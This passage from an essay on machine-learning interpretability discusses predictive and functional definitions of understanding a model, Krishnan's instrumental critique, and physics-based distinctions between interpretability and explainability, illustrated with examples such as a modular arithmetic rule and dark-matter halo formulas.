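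### What a model does, how it works and why

Räz limits his study to functional interpretability, his term for understanding the function from inputs to outputs that a trained model computes. He separates this from understanding how the model works inside and from understanding why its outputs fit the world or fail to. He argues that knowing what a model does is necessary but not sufficient for understanding it. It is necessary because nobody can explain why a model's outputs match the facts without knowing something about those outputs.

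Even functional interpretability requires more than a good simulation score, because it concerns the whole function. One criterion Räz takes from the philosophy of science is that a person can foresee a model's general consequences without calculating. The lender's model gives savings a positive weight, so a person can see that saving more would never turn any applicant's approval into a refusal.

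Understanding how a model works matters when two accounts of it fit all the known cases. Lee and colleagues imagine a program that translates English into Spanish, where the word for "doctor" has a masculine and a feminine form. In its training data, every man is a doctor and every doctor is a man. Researchers find a unit in the network that makes the translation masculine. The unit may respond to doctors or to men, and either account predicts the right output for every sentence like those in the training data. The two accounts make different predictions for a sentence about a woman who is a doctor. If the unit responds to doctors, the program will use the masculine form for her, which would be a sign of bias.

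A further prediction can settle this question too, but somebody has to think of the right sentence to try. Knowing about the mechanism can suggest that sentence, just as reading the weights suggested the apartment with three bathrooms. Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that society needs to understand how trained systems work as a whole for purposes such as safety, and that explaining them piece by piece does not provide that understanding.

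Räz's argument shows that understanding a model takes more than being able to predict it. The predictive definition could still be a correct account of one part of understanding, and he thinks the other parts depend on that one.

### Interpretability as a means to something else

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, questions whether interpretability is worth pursuing for its own sake. She argues that the word has no precise meaning for algorithms, and that people often want interpretability for a further purpose, such as justifying decisions or avoiding discrimination. She thinks they should name that purpose and consider other ways to achieve it. For instance, a regulator could look for discrimination by comparing a lender's approval rates for men and women with similar finances, without being able to predict any individual decision.

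Justification may also require something other than an account of the mechanism. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also called *Against Interpretability*, reports her comparison with a person who is asked why they gave an answer and describes how their neurons are firing. The description might be true, and a scientist might use it to predict the person's next answer, but it gives no reason to think the answer is right.

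*EIS II*, an essay by Stephen Casper, makes a similar point with a parable based on a real failure in 2015, when a Google image-recognition program labelled black people as gorillas. One researcher studies the network's neurons and develops a detailed account of the fault, but a repair based on it makes the program label many gorillas as humans. Another researcher knows nothing about neural networks but notices that the training data include very few black people. Retraining the program on more representative data mostly fixes the problem. The parable is largely invented, so it is not evidence that checking the data usually works better. A reader commented under the essay that, as of 2018, Google's solution was to stop the program from labelling anything as a gorilla.

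Sometimes there may be no good alternative to inspection. In the pneumonia project, for example, reading the rules revealed the asthma problem, which could not be detected from the test data.

Räz replies to Krishnan that interpretability is not a bad goal just because people can reach it in different ways for different models. Mathematicians also prove theorems by many methods, and it is still fairly easy to check whether a given proof works. This reply answers her complaint about vagueness better than it answers her argument about means, since even a clear concept may be the wrong one to pursue in a particular case.

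Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept. Her argument allows people to keep using the predictive definition, provided they state what they want the predictions for. *GFGE* (2026) includes a purpose in its own definition of interpretability, which is how well an observer can understand the structures or mechanisms in a model that are relevant to a question. It treats the benefit to users as something to evaluate separately. The apartment experiments support this separation, because the visible weights that made the model easiest to predict also made it harder for people to correct its mistake.

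### Understanding a rule without foreseeing its result

Someone may also understand a mechanism completely and still be unable to predict what it will produce. Take a rule that multiplies a number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 16. Starting from 7, it gives 6, 1, 8 and 11. The rule is easy to learn, but few people could name the tenth number without working through the nine before it. Some computer programs use similar rules with much larger numbers to generate sequences that look random.

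Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, compare large neural networks with such generators, whose outputs a person could work out in principle but not in practice. Their review distinguishes a model's structure from its scientific content. Interpretability concerns the structure. A model is more interpretable when a person can more easily compute or approximate its outputs, which is close to the predictive definition. Explainability concerns the scientific content, or how the model's parts correspond to existing knowledge of the world.

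A person may be able to predict a model much better than they understand the principles behind it, or the reverse. Cosmologists use a short formula to describe how the density of dark matter changes with distance from the centre of a halo, the cloud of dark matter around a galaxy. They understand how each number in the formula changes the curve, but they cannot explain why the density follows that curve. By contrast, a detailed simulation of the universe may rest on Newton's law of gravity, so physicists know the principle behind its steps. But it has far too many steps to work through by hand, and even the finished simulation may not explain the shapes of galaxies.

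Gambhir and colleagues argue that a model must be at least partly interpretable to be explainable. Some predictions in particle physics involve nearly impossible calculations, but physicists can still tell how the answer depends on the strength of the force. They can also predict closed orbits from the form of Newton's law without knowing the value of its constant.

The small number rule allows a prediction of this kind. Multiplying an odd number by 5 and adding 3 gives an even number, and doing the same to an even number gives an odd one. Subtracting multiples of 16 doesn't change whether the result is odd or even. Anyone who understands the rule can therefore predict that its outputs will always alternate between odd and even, though they may not be able to name the tenth. By contrast, a person can use a look-up table to predict every case it lists, but it contains nothing about any other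 case. Gambhir and colleagues place it at the bottom of their scale of explainability.

These examples show that the predictive definition should cover only what a person can work out in reasonable time, and that researchers have to specify what the person must predict. A forest that takes eight hours to simulate is hard to interpret if the task is to predict one applicant's result, even for someone who knows exactly how its trees vote. But the same person can immediately predict that changing a feature no tree uses won't change any applicant's result.
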